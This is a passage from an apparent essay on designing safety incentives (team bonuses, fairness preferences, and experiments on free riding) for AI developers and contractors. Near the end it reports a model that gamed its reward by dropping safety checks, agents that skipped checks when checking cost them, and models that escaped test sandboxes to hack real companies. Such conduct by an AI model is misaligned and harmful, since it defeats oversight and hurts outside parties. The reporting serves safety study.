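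If the principal can see effort and the party doesn't mind risk, the best contract gives the party this half share. If effort is hidden, the principal must offer the party more than half of each extra dollar, but less than the full dollar that would be best for a self-interested party. If the party dislikes risk, the share is lower. As the party's concern for equality grows, it outweighs both incentives and risk, and the contract approaches an equal split. The argument still works if the party considers a different share fair, such as a third or a tenth.

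Englmaier and Wambach find that the principal may have to tie a party's pay to profit that the party did nothing to produce, because the party resents being left out of it. The principal may also have to ignore a measure that reveals more about effort than profit does. Both results contradict the informativeness principle, though the second fails if the party takes its own effort into account when it compares pay. An equal split of profit would be a poor safety contract for an AI developer, because next year's profit depends far more on the model's sales than on faults that nobody has found yet. If engineers do compare themselves with shareholders, a developer might do better to give them a steady share of profit and pay for safety work separately, though in Englmaier and Wambach's model any separate bonus brings back some inequality.

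Englmaier and Wambach add a second party and find a reason for team pay even though the parties work on unrelated tasks and the principal can measure each one's result. Tying each party's pay partly to the other's result keeps their pay closer together, so they demand less compensation for the risk of inequality. If the parties care about equality with each other above all else, the best contract bases everyone's pay on total profit alone.

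The table shows how much the expected payment to a firm with an individual bonus depends on the setting, when the firm has no better alternative.

| Setting | Self-interested firm | Firm that dislikes inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Compares itself with the other firm; no penalties | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| Compares itself with the other firm; penalties allowed | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Compares itself with the other firm; penalties allowed; dislikes risk | 1.28 | 1.43 |
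| Compares itself with the developer; no penalties | 2.67 | 3.33 |

(The firm in the third row feels envy but not guilt.)

A principal usually knows whether a party can afford a penalty, and it can ask how much risk the party is willing to bear. It is harder to tell whom the party compares itself with. Bartling and von Siemens argue that people compare themselves mainly with others inside the same company, so a merger can change whom they compare themselves with. They cite a case study of USAir's merger with Piedmont Aviation, whose employees had less generous pay. After the unions resisted a two-tier arrangement, USAir raised Piedmont's pay, and a projected gain of $206 million became a loss of $63 million. An AI developer that buys its testing contractor could face similar demands for higher pay, especially if its own engineers hold valuable shares.

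### Partners with different abilities

In the audit example, each firm has its own result, but many AI projects have a single result to which partners contribute different skills. *Inequity-aversion and relative kindness intention jointly determine the expenditure of effort* (Han, Rapoport and Zhao, 2017) models two partners in such a project. The principal can see only whether the project succeeds, and pays both partners the same bonus if it does. The partners can see each other's contributions and compare what they have left after the cost of their effort.

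If the partners are identical, envy and guilt make no difference in this model. They receive the same bonus and choose the same effort, so there is nothing to envy or feel guilty about. They therefore still free ride as usual under an equal team bonus, even if they all dislike inequality.

This changes when one partner's effort contributes more to the project but both can work equally hard. If they were selfish, the more productive partner would work harder and end up with less than the other after its costs. Han and colleagues find that inequity-averse partners instead settle on the same effort, which is higher than either would choose if selfish. They conclude that a principal should look for partners with different productivity but similar capacity for work.

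This conclusion needs some caution. When the partners' efforts do little to reinforce each other, the formulas imply that even a tiny difference in productivity nearly doubles effort, although identical partners wouldn't raise theirs at all. The partners would choose the higher effort if each expected the other to match it exactly. But under the model's payoffs, the less productive partner would do better to cut back unless its guilt were strong, and guilt of 0.25 isn't strong enough to prevent this.

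The results for partners with unequal capacity are more useful. Suppose a ten-person testing firm is already doing all it can, while the developer could do much more. If effort is cheap, even a selfish developer would do more than the testing firm. Envy makes the developer hold back, because the testing firm gets the same bonus for less work. With envy of 1, the developer makes half the effort a selfish one would, provided this is still more than the testing firm can manage. If effort is expensive, guilt can push the developer to do more than a selfish one would.

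Han and colleagues also allow a partner to consider the other's intentions. If the developer recognises that the testing firm is working at full capacity, it resents the difference less. In their formula, a kindness effect of 0.5 raises the developer's effort from half to two thirds of the selfish level. A principal could encourage this by showing each partner the other's capacity and how much of it the other has used. It could also help the weaker partner do more, for example by training its staff or giving it better access to the model.

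The model takes the equal team bonus as given, so a principal can't use it to decide when such a bonus is better than individual contracts. It also leaves out the simplest remedy for the developer's resentment, which is to pay a larger bonus to the partner that does more. The envious partner in the example holds back because both partners get the same bonus for unequal work.

### Parties that enjoy coming first

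Some people who finish ahead feel pride instead of guilt, which makes β negative in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If the firms in the audit example had pride of 0.25 instead of guilt of 0.25, the individual bonus would fall further, from 2.47 to 2.30, and the case for a relative contract would be stronger.

Ji, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Research on the Tournament Incentive Mechanism of the Safety Behavior*, apply this idea to construction workers. Two workers each choose how much to invest in working safely, a manager scores them, and the one with the higher score gets the larger payment. A worker's effort is proportional to

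(1 + pride + envy) × the gap between the two payments.

With pride of 0.25 and envy of 0.5, a gap of 100 motivates the workers as much as a gap of 175 would motivate self-interested ones. As in the one-firm contract, only the gap affects effort. Differences in ability weaken the incentive. If one worker finds safety work much harder than the other does, that worker has little chance of winning and invests less, which allows the stronger worker to invest less too. Ji and colleagues recommend that managers group workers of similar ability or train those who are behind.

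These results come from a model, not from observations of workers. The finding that cautious workers invest more in safety follows almost directly from the assumption that they find safety work less burdensome. A more important limitation for AI projects is the assumption that workers neither help nor sabotage each other. This assumption might be reasonable for two people who each have to remember to fasten a harness, but not for testing firms, because a contest gives them a reason to withhold warnings from each other, and more reason if they enjoy winning. A developer could avoid this problem by limiting the contest to tasks on which the firms have nothing useful to tell each other, and paying a team bonus for the rest.

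## Checking the theory against experiments and workplaces

Most experiments on team pay measure how much people produce rather than how safely they work. These experiments can still show whether people free-ride as much as the formulas predict, and which contracts do better in practice. The most relevant evidence on accidents comes from a laboratory, where the "accidents" were random draws that cost students money.

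### Free riding in the laboratory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, compared several ways of paying groups of six, using 408 students at New York University. In each of 25 rounds, every student chose an effort from 0 to 100, at a cost of the effort squared divided by 100. The group earned 1.5 for each unit of total effort, plus or minus a random amount, and students couldn't see each other's choices. The efficient effort was 75 per student.

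Under equal sharing, a self-interested student should choose an effort level of 12.5. Average effort began at 35 and fell to 19 by the last round. If everyone had chosen that final average, the group would have kept about 43% of the maximum net value, compared with the 31% that the earlier formula gives for six parties. The theory was a little too pessimistic, but effort was still falling towards the predicted level when the experiment ended. A group's good behaviour in the first months of an AI project may therefore not predict how it behaves later.

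The experiment also compared Holmström's group target with a contest. Under the group target, members shared the revenue if they produced at least 450 and received almost nothing if they didn't. In the contest, two groups each shared their own revenue, but the group that produced less paid the other 360. Both schemes could in theory lead everyone to choose 75, but Nalbantian and Schotter found that groups produced more in the contest than under any of the schemes with a target.

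The payoff numbers may explain this. If everyone chose 75, bad luck would still make the group miss the target about half the time, so each member would net only 3.5 on average. Under equal sharing, each could net 17 with hardly any effort. Once five members had dropped to 12.5, the group could not reach the target even with maximum effort from the sixth and the best possible luck. By contrast, in a contest between two groups making equally little effort, a little more effort always improves the chance of winning.

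This is good evidence that a contest can raise effort. It doesn't test the main objections to using one for safety, which are that groups may withhold warnings from each other or sabotage each other's work, because these groups could do neither.

Groups that started with equal sharing made less effort in nearly every round of the next scheme than groups that used that scheme from the beginning. A board that introduces a team bonus after years of neglected safety work will probably get a weaker response than it would from a new project.

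Some of the students worked under individual monitoring instead. A student earned 112.5 for choosing an effort of 75, but only 18.75 if a random check caught them doing less. By the experiment's formula, the chance of a check must be at least 60% to deter a self-interested student. Monitoring produced high effort when checks were frequent enough, but only 30 of the 408 students took part in this comparison. Rarer checks would be enough if the students had more to lose, as in Fallah and Jordan's inspection model.

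### When the lowest effort decides the result

Identical parties have no reason to free-ride when the result depends on the lowest effort, but they can all settle at a low level. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked students in groups of 14 to 16 to each choose a number from 1 to 7 over several rounds. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but choosing a higher number cost more. Every student would have earned the most if all had chosen 7, yet the lowest number fell to 1 in every group. Most pairs reached 7 when the same two students played together in every round.

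Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tried to raise effort in groups of four that had settled at a low level. Raising the bonus for a higher minimum effort helped, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Groups that had recovered mostly kept up their effort when the bonus later fell. This suggests the increase worked partly as a signal to try again together. If three firms hold copies of a model's weights and all have lax security, the principal could try a modest, well-publicised bonus before paying the full price of Winter's contract.

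Goodwill may not be enough to motivate effort in team projects. *Inter-Firm Social Dilemmas with Agency Risk* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2020) cites an experiment in which workers repaid generous wages with extra effort, but less so in teams, especially when the team's output depended on the lowest or highest effort by any one member.

*The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School* (2022) describes two pilot trials with more than 250 students in a graduate mathematics class. Study groups of three or four were randomly assigned to rewards based on the group's lowest score, rewards based on its highest score, or no such reward. The trials provided some evidence that these rewards can affect test scores. However, a study group doesn't fail an exam because of one careless member, so the trials only loosely test shared security.

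### Team pay in real workplaces

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved its workers from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by about 14% on average, even though free riding should have lowered output. The most productive workers tended to join teams first, and the earliest teams gained the most. The plant changed how people worked at the same time as their pay, so the 14% isn't the effect of team pay alone.

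A later trial avoids both problems. *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain randomly chose about half the shops and offered their staff a bonus for beating a sales target, while the work itself stayed the same. Sales and customer numbers both rose by about 3%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit. When the chain extended the bonus to every shop, the other shops caught up.

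A team bonus can therefore be worth paying even when there is a free-riding problem. But the trial measured sales, not injuries or mistakes, and the shops suited a team bonus better than a safety project would. The average shop had only seven workers, tills recorded sales every day, and employees could easily help each other by serving a queue or preparing sandwiches for the next shift.

Friebel and colleagues' most useful result for AI projects is that the bonus had much less effect in shops with more workers who weren't eligible for it, and none above a certain level. For tax reasons, the chain had to exclude workers in small part-time jobs, who made up about 30% of the staff. Workers who could get the bonus apparently couldn't persuade the others to work harder. A developer that gives a safety bonus to its own engineers but not to the contractors beside them could have the same problem.

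Group size also matters, though the evidence is mixed. *Incentive Strength and Teacher Productivity* examined how group bonuses for teachers affected their pupils' test scores. When a teacher was responsible for a tiny share of the group's results, raising that share by 10 percentage points raised scores by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. The gain faded as the share grew. If this holds elsewhere, splitting a group of fifty into groups of five would help much more than splitting a group of five into smaller ones. In the bakery trial, larger shops responded at least as well as smaller ones, but even the larger shops were small organisations.

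### Accidents that harm other firms

The experiment by Cason and colleagues more closely resembles the problem of several AI developers. In it, 184 Purdue University students played in groups of four "firms" for 15 rounds. Each firm started a round with revenue of 35, and every accident in the group cost each of the four firms 15. Effort ranged from 0 to 10 and cost 1 per unit. A firm's chance of an accident fell from 90% at no effort to 32% at an effort of 3 and 13% at an effort of 10.

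An accident therefore caused 60 in damage, but the responsible firm bore only 15 of it. A self-interested owner should choose an effort of 3, although 8 would be best for the group. In the baseline treatment, the owner chose the effort directly. In the other three treatments, a separate player, acting as the employee, chose the effort and bore its cost. The owner saw whether an accident happened but not how much effort the employee chose.

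The three treatments differed in how the owner could pay the employee. In the first, the owner paid a fixed wage and could add an optional bonus after seeing the number of accidents. In the second, the owner set a conditional wage, committing in advance to one amount if the employee had an accident and another if not. The third allowed both the conditional wage and the optional bonus. The table gives averages for rounds 5 to 14.

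| Treatment | Effort predicted for selfish players | Actual effort | Rounds with an accident at the firm | Earnings per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner chooses effort | 3 | 4.4 | 27% | 14.6 |
| Fixed wage and optional bonus | 0 | 3.2 | 44% | 5.7 |
| Conditional wage | 1 | 2.9 | 49% | 2.9 |
| Conditional wage and optional bonus | 1 | 3.9 | 35% | 9.9 |

Accidents were clearly more common when effort was hidden, and combining both kinds of pay limited them most. Employees made no effort in 10% of their choices under the combination, compared with 23% under the fixed wage and bonus and 29% under the conditional wage alone.

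Cason and colleagues conclude that the combination nearly solves the problem of hidden effort, because effort, earnings and observed accidents did not differ significantly from the baseline. This may slightly overstate its success. Each treatment had only six or seven independent groups, and 35% is noticeably more than 27%. When they compared the accident probabilities implied by the players' effort, which removes the role of chance, the baseline was significantly safer.

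They explain the combination's success partly by trust and partly by risk. An owner who promised a high wage for avoiding an accident could go into debt if two other firms had accidents, since those alone would cost 30. The optional bonus let the owner see the outcome before deciding whether to pay. But the simple one-party contract also explains much of the pattern. Under the combination, an employee who avoided an accident received about 11 more on average than one who didn't, compared with about 6 more in the other two employee treatments. A self-interested employee would choose an effort of 1 for a gap of 6 and an effort of 2 for a gap of 11. Actual effort was about two units higher throughout, probably because of goodwill between players who stayed together for all 15 rounds.

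The contracts depended only on the firm's own accidents, so this was not a test of team pay between firms. But owners cut the optional bonus by about 1.7 for each accident at another firm. Employees therefore bore some of the risk from firms they could not influence, much as they would under a group penalty.

Even the owners who chose effort directly chose well below 8. A fine of 45 on the responsible firm would have made it bear the full 60, but its revenue was only 35. Better incentive pay within each firm does not solve this problem between firms.

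After a round in which employees had made little effort and avoided an accident by luck, their next effort was about 0.8 lower than after a more predictable result. This could be a serious problem in AI safety, where most careless projects go a long time without an incident. The instructions called the outcomes X and Y and never mentioned accidents, so players may have felt less responsible than an engineer would for a real accident.

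### Do companies care about fairness?

There is only weak evidence that a company can feel envy and guilt, as the contracts for inequity-averse parties assumed. *Revealed distributional preferences* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014) compared how individuals and small teams divided money between themselves and others. A substantial share of the individuals were inequity averse, but none of the teams were. Teams were much more likely than individuals to favour the division with the largest total. A company differs from a small laboratory team, but it also makes decisions through discussion, and its shareholders expect a profit.

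Managers may still act on their own sense of fairness. Cêtre and Lobeck (2023), in *Principal's distributive preferences and the incentivization of agents*, assigned 113 participants in Paris to act as managers, each with two workers of different ability. Each manager chose 16 times between two pay contracts. Usually one contract paid the workers more equally and the other produced more output.

Some managers received a fixed income, while others earned more when their workers produced more. Both groups gave up output for equality, but the managers whose pay depended on output were about 26 percentage points more likely to choose the unequal contract. Among those on a fixed income, 24% chose the more equal contract at least 14 times out of 16, compared with fewer than 9% of the other group.

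These managers cared about inequality between their workers, not about whether another company earned more than theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for fairness rules inside a developer than for envy between a developer and a cloud provider. It also suggests that senior staff with valuable shares will give up less to make pay equal.

A principal should therefore treat a company as self-interested unless it has evidence otherwise, because wrongly assuming that the company is inequity-averse can be expensive. In the example with two testing firms, an individual bonus of 2.47 was enough for inequity-averse firms, while self-interested ones needed 3.33. A self-interested firm offered 2.47 expects its work to add only 0.74 to its pay, which doesn't cover the cost of 1, so it skips the work. Offering 3.33 to an inequity-averse firm wastes about 0.69 on average but still gets the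 work done. The argument is different for a testing firm run by its two founders, because their feelings about pay may well decide what the firm does.

### What construction clients and contractors say

Large construction projects have used shared safety incentives for years. *The Use of Commercial Frameworks to Drive Exceptional Health & Safety Performance* (RMIT University Centre for Construction Work Health and Safety Research, 2016) draws much of its evidence from interviews with 32 people from Australia, Britain and the United States. In some Australian alliances, where the client and contractors share savings and cost overruns, safety results affect how much of the savings the contractors receive. Earlier projects paid contractors extra for results above a minimum. In more recent ones, contractors can instead lose part of their share if safety falls below a set level or a serious incident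 occurs.

Clients generally thought safety targets and incentives focused attention on safety, but they weren't sure that the quality of safety management improved. Contractors, especially the largest, said the money didn't change how they approached safety. They disliked penalties, which they said could damage cooperation and fell more on head offices than on the people doing the work. Both sides also described under-reporting when pay depended on injury counts.

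Contractors have an obvious interest in telling clients that penalties don't work. They warn that they may add the cost of a possible penalty to their bids, which is plausible. The client would then pay more, but the increase works like a flat fee. The contractor receives it whether or not it is penalized, so the penalty gives it as much reason to work as it did before the increase.

The point about head offices is more worrying, because a penalty on a testing firm may never reach the engineer who decides whether to spend another afternoon looking for faults. In the experiment with the four firms, an owner's losses did little to motivate an employee unless the owner passed them on.

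In a study by the RMIT University Centre for Construction Work Health and Safety Research, the international projects with the best safety reputations had no direct financial incentives for safety. They worked closely with contractors, measured safety culture and published league tables, and contractors used good records to win later work. However, the researchers chose these projects because they were successful, so the comparison can't show that financial incentives were unnecessary. A reputation that wins future contracts is also a financial incentive, and it is probably stronger for a testing firm with many potential clients than for a cloud provider with few rivals.

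### A fair test for an AI project

None of these studies measured whether a team-based contract makes a shared technical system safer. A developer could test this by randomly assigning types of contract to testing jobs done by different teams. One group of teams would receive a team bonus, another an individual bonus and a third a flat fee equal to what the others could expect to earn. Without the flat-fee group, the developer could mistake the effect of higher pay for the effect of the incentives. The team bonus would have to include every party that works on the job, because the bakery trial suggests that leaving some out could hide the effect.

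An outside evaluator could plant faults in the models and test machines and count how many the parties find, since counting serious incidents would take too long. Suppose each job contains 20 planted faults, teams on a flat fee find 60% of them, and the true detection rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%, the developer would need about 53 jobs under each contract, or roughly 160 in total. That is far fewer than the 1,140 project-years per group in the earlier incident example. It is still a lot for one company, but several developers could share the trial.

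The bonus should depend on an ordinary measure, such as an audit, not on the planted faults. Otherwise the trial would show only that people look for what they are paid to find. The evaluator should also record what the parties fail to tell each other. For example, it could give one testing firm evidence of a new attack that threatens the others and see whether the firm shares it. This would directly test the main objection to relative contracts.

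Each team should keep the same contract throughout, since the New York experiment showed that one scheme can affect behaviour under the next. The trial should also continue well beyond the first payment, because effort may start high and then fall. The evaluator should also check the real faults that the parties find and fix. If a team bonus leads the parties to find more planted faults but not more real ones, they may simply have learned to recognise the plants.

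## Rewarding safety across teams inside one AI developer

Unlike a customer dealing with separate firms, a company that builds an AI system with its own staff can pay its teams, move people between them and dismiss anyone who neglects the work. Its engineers also work beside the same colleagues for months or years, see some of what they do and compare pay with them.

Dismissal makes more sense as a response to proven neglect than as a penalty for bad results. The threat of dismissal after a bad result might replace a bonus, since a firm in the one-party example that could lose 1.67 after a bad result needed no more pay than the work cost, and losing a good job could easily hurt an engineer that much. But a party that did the work still had a bad result one time in five, so a manager who dismissed people for bad results would keep losing careful engineers. The threat is also weak if a rival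 would hire a dismissed engineer within a month.

### Colleagues who can stop cooperating

*Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) shows that people who work together repeatedly can give each other a reason to work, in which case the best contract may be a modest group bonus. *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2005) restates the result in a simple model with two parties who can see each other's effort.

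Suppose two self-interested teams at a developer each face an audit of their own work every quarter, with the same costs, chances of passing and protection from penalties as the two testing firms. If they worked together only once, the company would again have to offer a bonus of 4.17 for both passing, which would cost it as much as individual bonuses.

Now suppose each team does its work as long as the other did so last quarter, and both stop for good once either skips it. With a bonus of 2.67, a team that skips the work for one quarter gains 0.36. In every later quarter it nets 0.67 instead of 0.71, a loss of 0.04. If a team values each quarter 90% as much as the one before, all later quarters together count as much as nine quarters now. The future loss is then also 0.36, so skipping the work no longer pays. In general, the smallest sufficient bonus is

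b = c / ((q1 + δ × q0) × (q1 − q0)),

where δ is the weight a team puts on the next quarter relative to this one. It is lower if the team may not exist next quarter.

| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Bonus if both pass | Expected pay per team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.17 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 2.03 |
| 0.7 | 2.90 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.67 | 1.71 |

Under a relative contract, which pays a team only if it passes and the other fails, each team gains when the other does nothing, so a threat to stop working deters nobody. The bonus would have to be 16.67, and each team would net 4.17 if both skipped the work, compared with 1.67 if both did it. Teams that know each other well could easily agree to skip it. They could also collude by taking turns to skip the work and make each other look good, as *Relational Contracts as a Foundation for Bonus Pools* (Glover and Xue, 2014) describes.

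Dai and Toikka found that linking staff members' pay also protects an employer that doesn't know all the actions its staff could take. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) shows that this holds even when people work independently. In simple symmetric cases, each person's pay should rise with the other's performance.

Che and Yoo's result depends on team members fearing punishment by their colleagues. Yang (2003), in *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring*, objects that an employer would notice the drop in performance during the punishment and break up the team, so colleagues who expect this have less reason to fear it. The argument also fails for a team with a known final quarter. Nobody can punish a colleague for skipping the work in that quarter, so everyone skips it. This removes the threat of punishment from the quarter before, and the same reasoning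 applies to every earlier quarter.

Yang shows that members of a short-lived team can still discipline each other if the last part of the work is worth the most. Suppose two engineers have two weeks to build a filter against a new attack. Each week of work costs an engineer 0.5. The chance that the filter works is 10%, 15%, 25%, 45% or 85% after zero, one, two, three or four person-weeks. If the engineers can't see each other's work, each needs a bonus of 1.67. If they meet after the first week, 1.43 is enough, because an engineer who finds that her colleague has done nothing will stop working. Her own second week would add only 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The employer can't undermine this threat by breaking up the team, since stopping is her best choice.

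### Whether the employer keeps its promise

The calculations so far assume that the company pays what it promised. An internal audit may be too subjective for a court to check, so managers could save money by falsely claiming that a team had failed. Kvaløy and Olsen study this case, assuming that both teams stop working if the company cheats either one. With bonuses of 2.67, the company owes 5.33 after a good quarter, and when δ is 0.9 it pays only if a pass is worth at least about 6.7 to it. When δ is 0.5, a pass has to be worth about 17.4. Kvaløy and Olsen find that a relative contract can be the better choice when nobody puts much weight on the future, because it can limit the most the company owes in any one quarter.

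The company could instead fix the total bonus in advance and let managers decide only how to divide it, so that they save nothing by rating a team poorly. But Glover and Xue point out that a fixed pool also pays people when everyone has done badly. A simpler solution for safety work is to let someone outside the management chain decide whether the teams passed.

### Naming one responsible person

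Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, argue that treating everyone as responsible, as a group bonus does, can leave nobody responsible. In their model, a project needs work from at least two people. Any member can start it and ask the others for help, and the others will help if asked. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded and is unwilling to punish someone who may not have caused the failure.

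Suppose a release fails its audit because nobody organised a test that needed engineers from two teams. Either team's leader could have organised it, but the employer can't tell which of them should have, so it blames neither. Both leaders expected this, so neither organised the test. The project fails even though the members have no trouble coordinating and the employer has plenty of money for rewards.

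The employer can solve this by naming in advance one person who will be blamed for a failure. She then has a reason to start the work and ask for help. This works only if the employer can't punish anyone else and everyone whose work is essential shares the credit for success. Naming someone is pointless if only one person can get help from the others, because that person is already responsible.

Holmström's group penalty requires an employer that will punish everyone for one person's omission. Li and Schnedler assume an employer that won't, which seems a better description of most managers deciding on promotions. Holmström's assumption fits a signed bonus formula better, because the company can no longer choose to spare anyone. When the model includes luck, an employer that holds a named leader responsible also has to accept that it will sometimes blame her for a failure she didn't cause.

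An AI developer that names its head of safety as the responsible person has to let her call on engineers from other teams. If the head of training can refuse her requests, the head of safety takes the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. She also has more reason than anyone to hide a fault, so someone else should keep the fault records.

### Company stock as a team reward

Stock is already a very large team-based contract at AI developers, because it pays every employee according to the value of the whole company. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) gives that average for 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and a reported value of $830 billion, so the average grant was worth about 1.8 millionths of the company.

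Suppose an engineer's safety work lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cut the company's value by 10%. The work is worth $830 million to the shareholders, but it adds only $1,500 to the expected value of her $1.5 million grant ($1.5 million × 10% × 1%). Even an engineer who had accumulated $15 million of stock over the years would gain only $15,000. The 2025 grants together came to about $6 billion, or 0.7% of the company, so free riding would remain severe even if the whole staff acted as one person.

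Shareholders also have only a partial interest in safety. Stock can't fall below zero, and its price doesn't include harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Stock also rewards anything else that raises the price, such as an earlier release. An ordinary engineer has little influence over the release date either, but a manager who sets it has a lot. Safety staff are also few. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

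Fore describes OpenAI's grants mainly as a way to keep staff from leaving for rivals, and mentions no safety condition. The chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no stock in the company, so he didn't receive this reward.

### Microsoft's security bonus

According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's target cash bonus in the year to June 2025. Financial results determined 70%, and products and culture 10% each. The board could score security at up to 200% of target and gave it 140%.

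Nadella's cash bonus was $9.56 million, on a target of $7.5 million. The security part therefore came to $1.05 million. Windows Central puts his total pay at $96.5 million, including about $84 million in stock. A security score of zero would have cost him about 1% of his pay, and a score of 100% instead of 140% would have cost him about 0.3%.

The measures behind the rest of Nadella's pay were much more precise. For the performance shares that vested that year, all four measures in the final year were of revenue growth, and the company's return relative to other large American companies then raised the payout by half. The board's reasons for the security score include Nadella's "personal commitment" and the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers assigned to a security programme. The board also cited progress in isolating production systems and detecting threats, which is closer to a useful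 measure, but the published account gives no numbers for it. The multitask result suggests that a vague measure with a small weight will draw less effort than precise measures with large weights.

GeekWire reports that this was the first year that security affected Microsoft's executive pay, and that the company was partly trying to appease regulators and lawmakers. Appeasing them may be useful in itself. Nadella also resembles Li and Schnedler's named leader, since he can order any team to help. However, a high score is weak evidence that the bonus improved security, because nobody knows what he would have done without it.

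### Safety work done by AI agents

Developers increasingly leave tests and reviews to AI agents. A bonus can't motivate these agents, so a developer has to rely on their training and instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares choosing an AI agent's reward to writing an incomplete contract, because the developer can't specify everything it wants. It also warns against assuming that AI agents will behave like the people in economic models.

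*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tested this with a text game. Each AI agent has to choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by paying a cost and giving up a reward of its own, and it can then post a warning. One version uses scripted partners, so that checking always leads to success for the team. Success is worth 1, and the agent's own forgone reward is 0.35. If checking costs k, the agent gains from it only if its share of the team's reward is at least

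0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share of 45%.

Some models followed this rule closely. GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when its share was just above the boundary and never when it was just below. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as consistent. But Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where it would lose by doing so, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both answered questions about the payoffs correctly. In their explanations, they sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

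In the full game, where the partner was also an AI agent, Opus 4.8 always checked when checking was free and still checked 46% of the time when it cost 0.30. Fable 5 helped much less than before, checking 56% of the time when checking was free and 6% when it cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any of the costs tested. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an AI agent that helps in a simple test will also help in a real workflow.

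Rewarding the team's success could make matters worse. In one experiment, an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions of a model called Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The model's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its use of checks fell from 51% to almost nothing. It had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When the experiment changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. The experiment used a small, artificial game, but a testing team could easily make the same mistake with AI agents that it judges only by their audit results.

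### A sample bonus for three teams

Suppose a developer wants its training, safety and product teams to share a quarterly bonus. An audit group that reports to the board checks the following work.

| Team | Work that the audit checks | How the team could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keeps full records of training runs and fixes reported faults | Fixes the easy faults first and disputes the rest |
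| Safety | Searches for faults with new methods and reports them promptly | Repeats familiar tests |
| Product | Delays the release until the fixes work, and monitors the model afterwards | Presses the others to call a fault minor |

The bonus could follow five rules.

1. All three teams receive the same bonus if the release passes, and none receives it if the release fails.
2. A fault that a team reports before the audit doesn't count against the release if someone has fixed it by then.
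3. The company spends any unearned bonus on extra outside testing, so managers save nothing when a release fails.
4. One named release lead can call on engineers from all three teams. Only her promotion can suffer if the release fails.
5. A central budget pays for checks by AI agents, and the auditors use unfamiliar tests to see whether the agents really made them.

The first and fourth rules are a compromise. Li and Schnedler's solution would let everyone except the lead keep the bonus after a failure. Under these rules, the formula automatically withholds the bonus from everyone, and managers direct any further blame only at the lead.

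To set the amount, suppose safety work costs each team the equivalent of $100,000 a quarter. The release passes with probability 0.9 if all three teams do the work, 0.6 if two do, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if none does. If the teams can see each other's work and expect to stay together, a bonus b is enough when

0.9b − 1 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.6b + δ × 0.3b.

The left side is what a team nets each quarter if every team works. The right side is a weighted average of what it nets in one quarter when it alone skips the work and in all later quarters, when no team works. The smallest sufficient bonus is $175,000 per team if δ is 0.9 and $222,000 if δ is 0.5. The company might therefore offer each team $225,000, at an average total cost of about $608,000 a quarter. Teams that worked together only once would need $333,000 each.

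The bonus would give each individual only a weak incentive. If a team has ten members who share its costs and bonus equally, each bears $10,000 of the cost and can earn $22,500. One member's work raises the chance of passing by perhaps 3 percentage points, which is worth $675 to her, far less than her $10,000 cost. She will do the work only if she takes pride in it or her colleagues and manager notice when she doesn't. They will probably notice missing records sooner than a half-hearted search for faults.

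Stock could also outweigh the bonus. For an engineer with $1.5 million in stock, a 1.5% rise in the share price is worth as much as the whole safety bonus. If the product team believes an early release would raise the price by that much, it may prefer to release a model that fails the audit. The company should therefore let the audit group block a release as well as withhold the bonus. Equal bonuses may prevent some envy between the teams, but they won't do much about differences in stock.

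The teams may also stop disciplining each other when they expect a reorganisation. In their last quarter together, a team's own work would cost $100,000 but add only $67,500 to its expected bonus. The company should raise the final bonus above $333,000 or keep the three teams together until the release is finished.

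## Sharing safety rewards and penalties between a developer and its contractors

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of outside companies during safety tests. All four developers had hired the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli firm that builds simulated networks for testing how well models carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a sealed simulation. But it had an internet connection, which Irregular says it left open unintentionally, and in a small fraction of the tests the models attacked real companies instead.

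Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the three affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in tests built by the same partner. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's model got into three companies' systems in May.

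### Who was responsible for what

The fullest accounts come from Anthropic and from Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Together they show that both companies had a part in three of the five safeguards below.

| Safeguard | Irregular's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the test network | Left internet access on | Did not check every route to the internet |
| Choosing a fictional target | Chose a name that matched a real website | None known |
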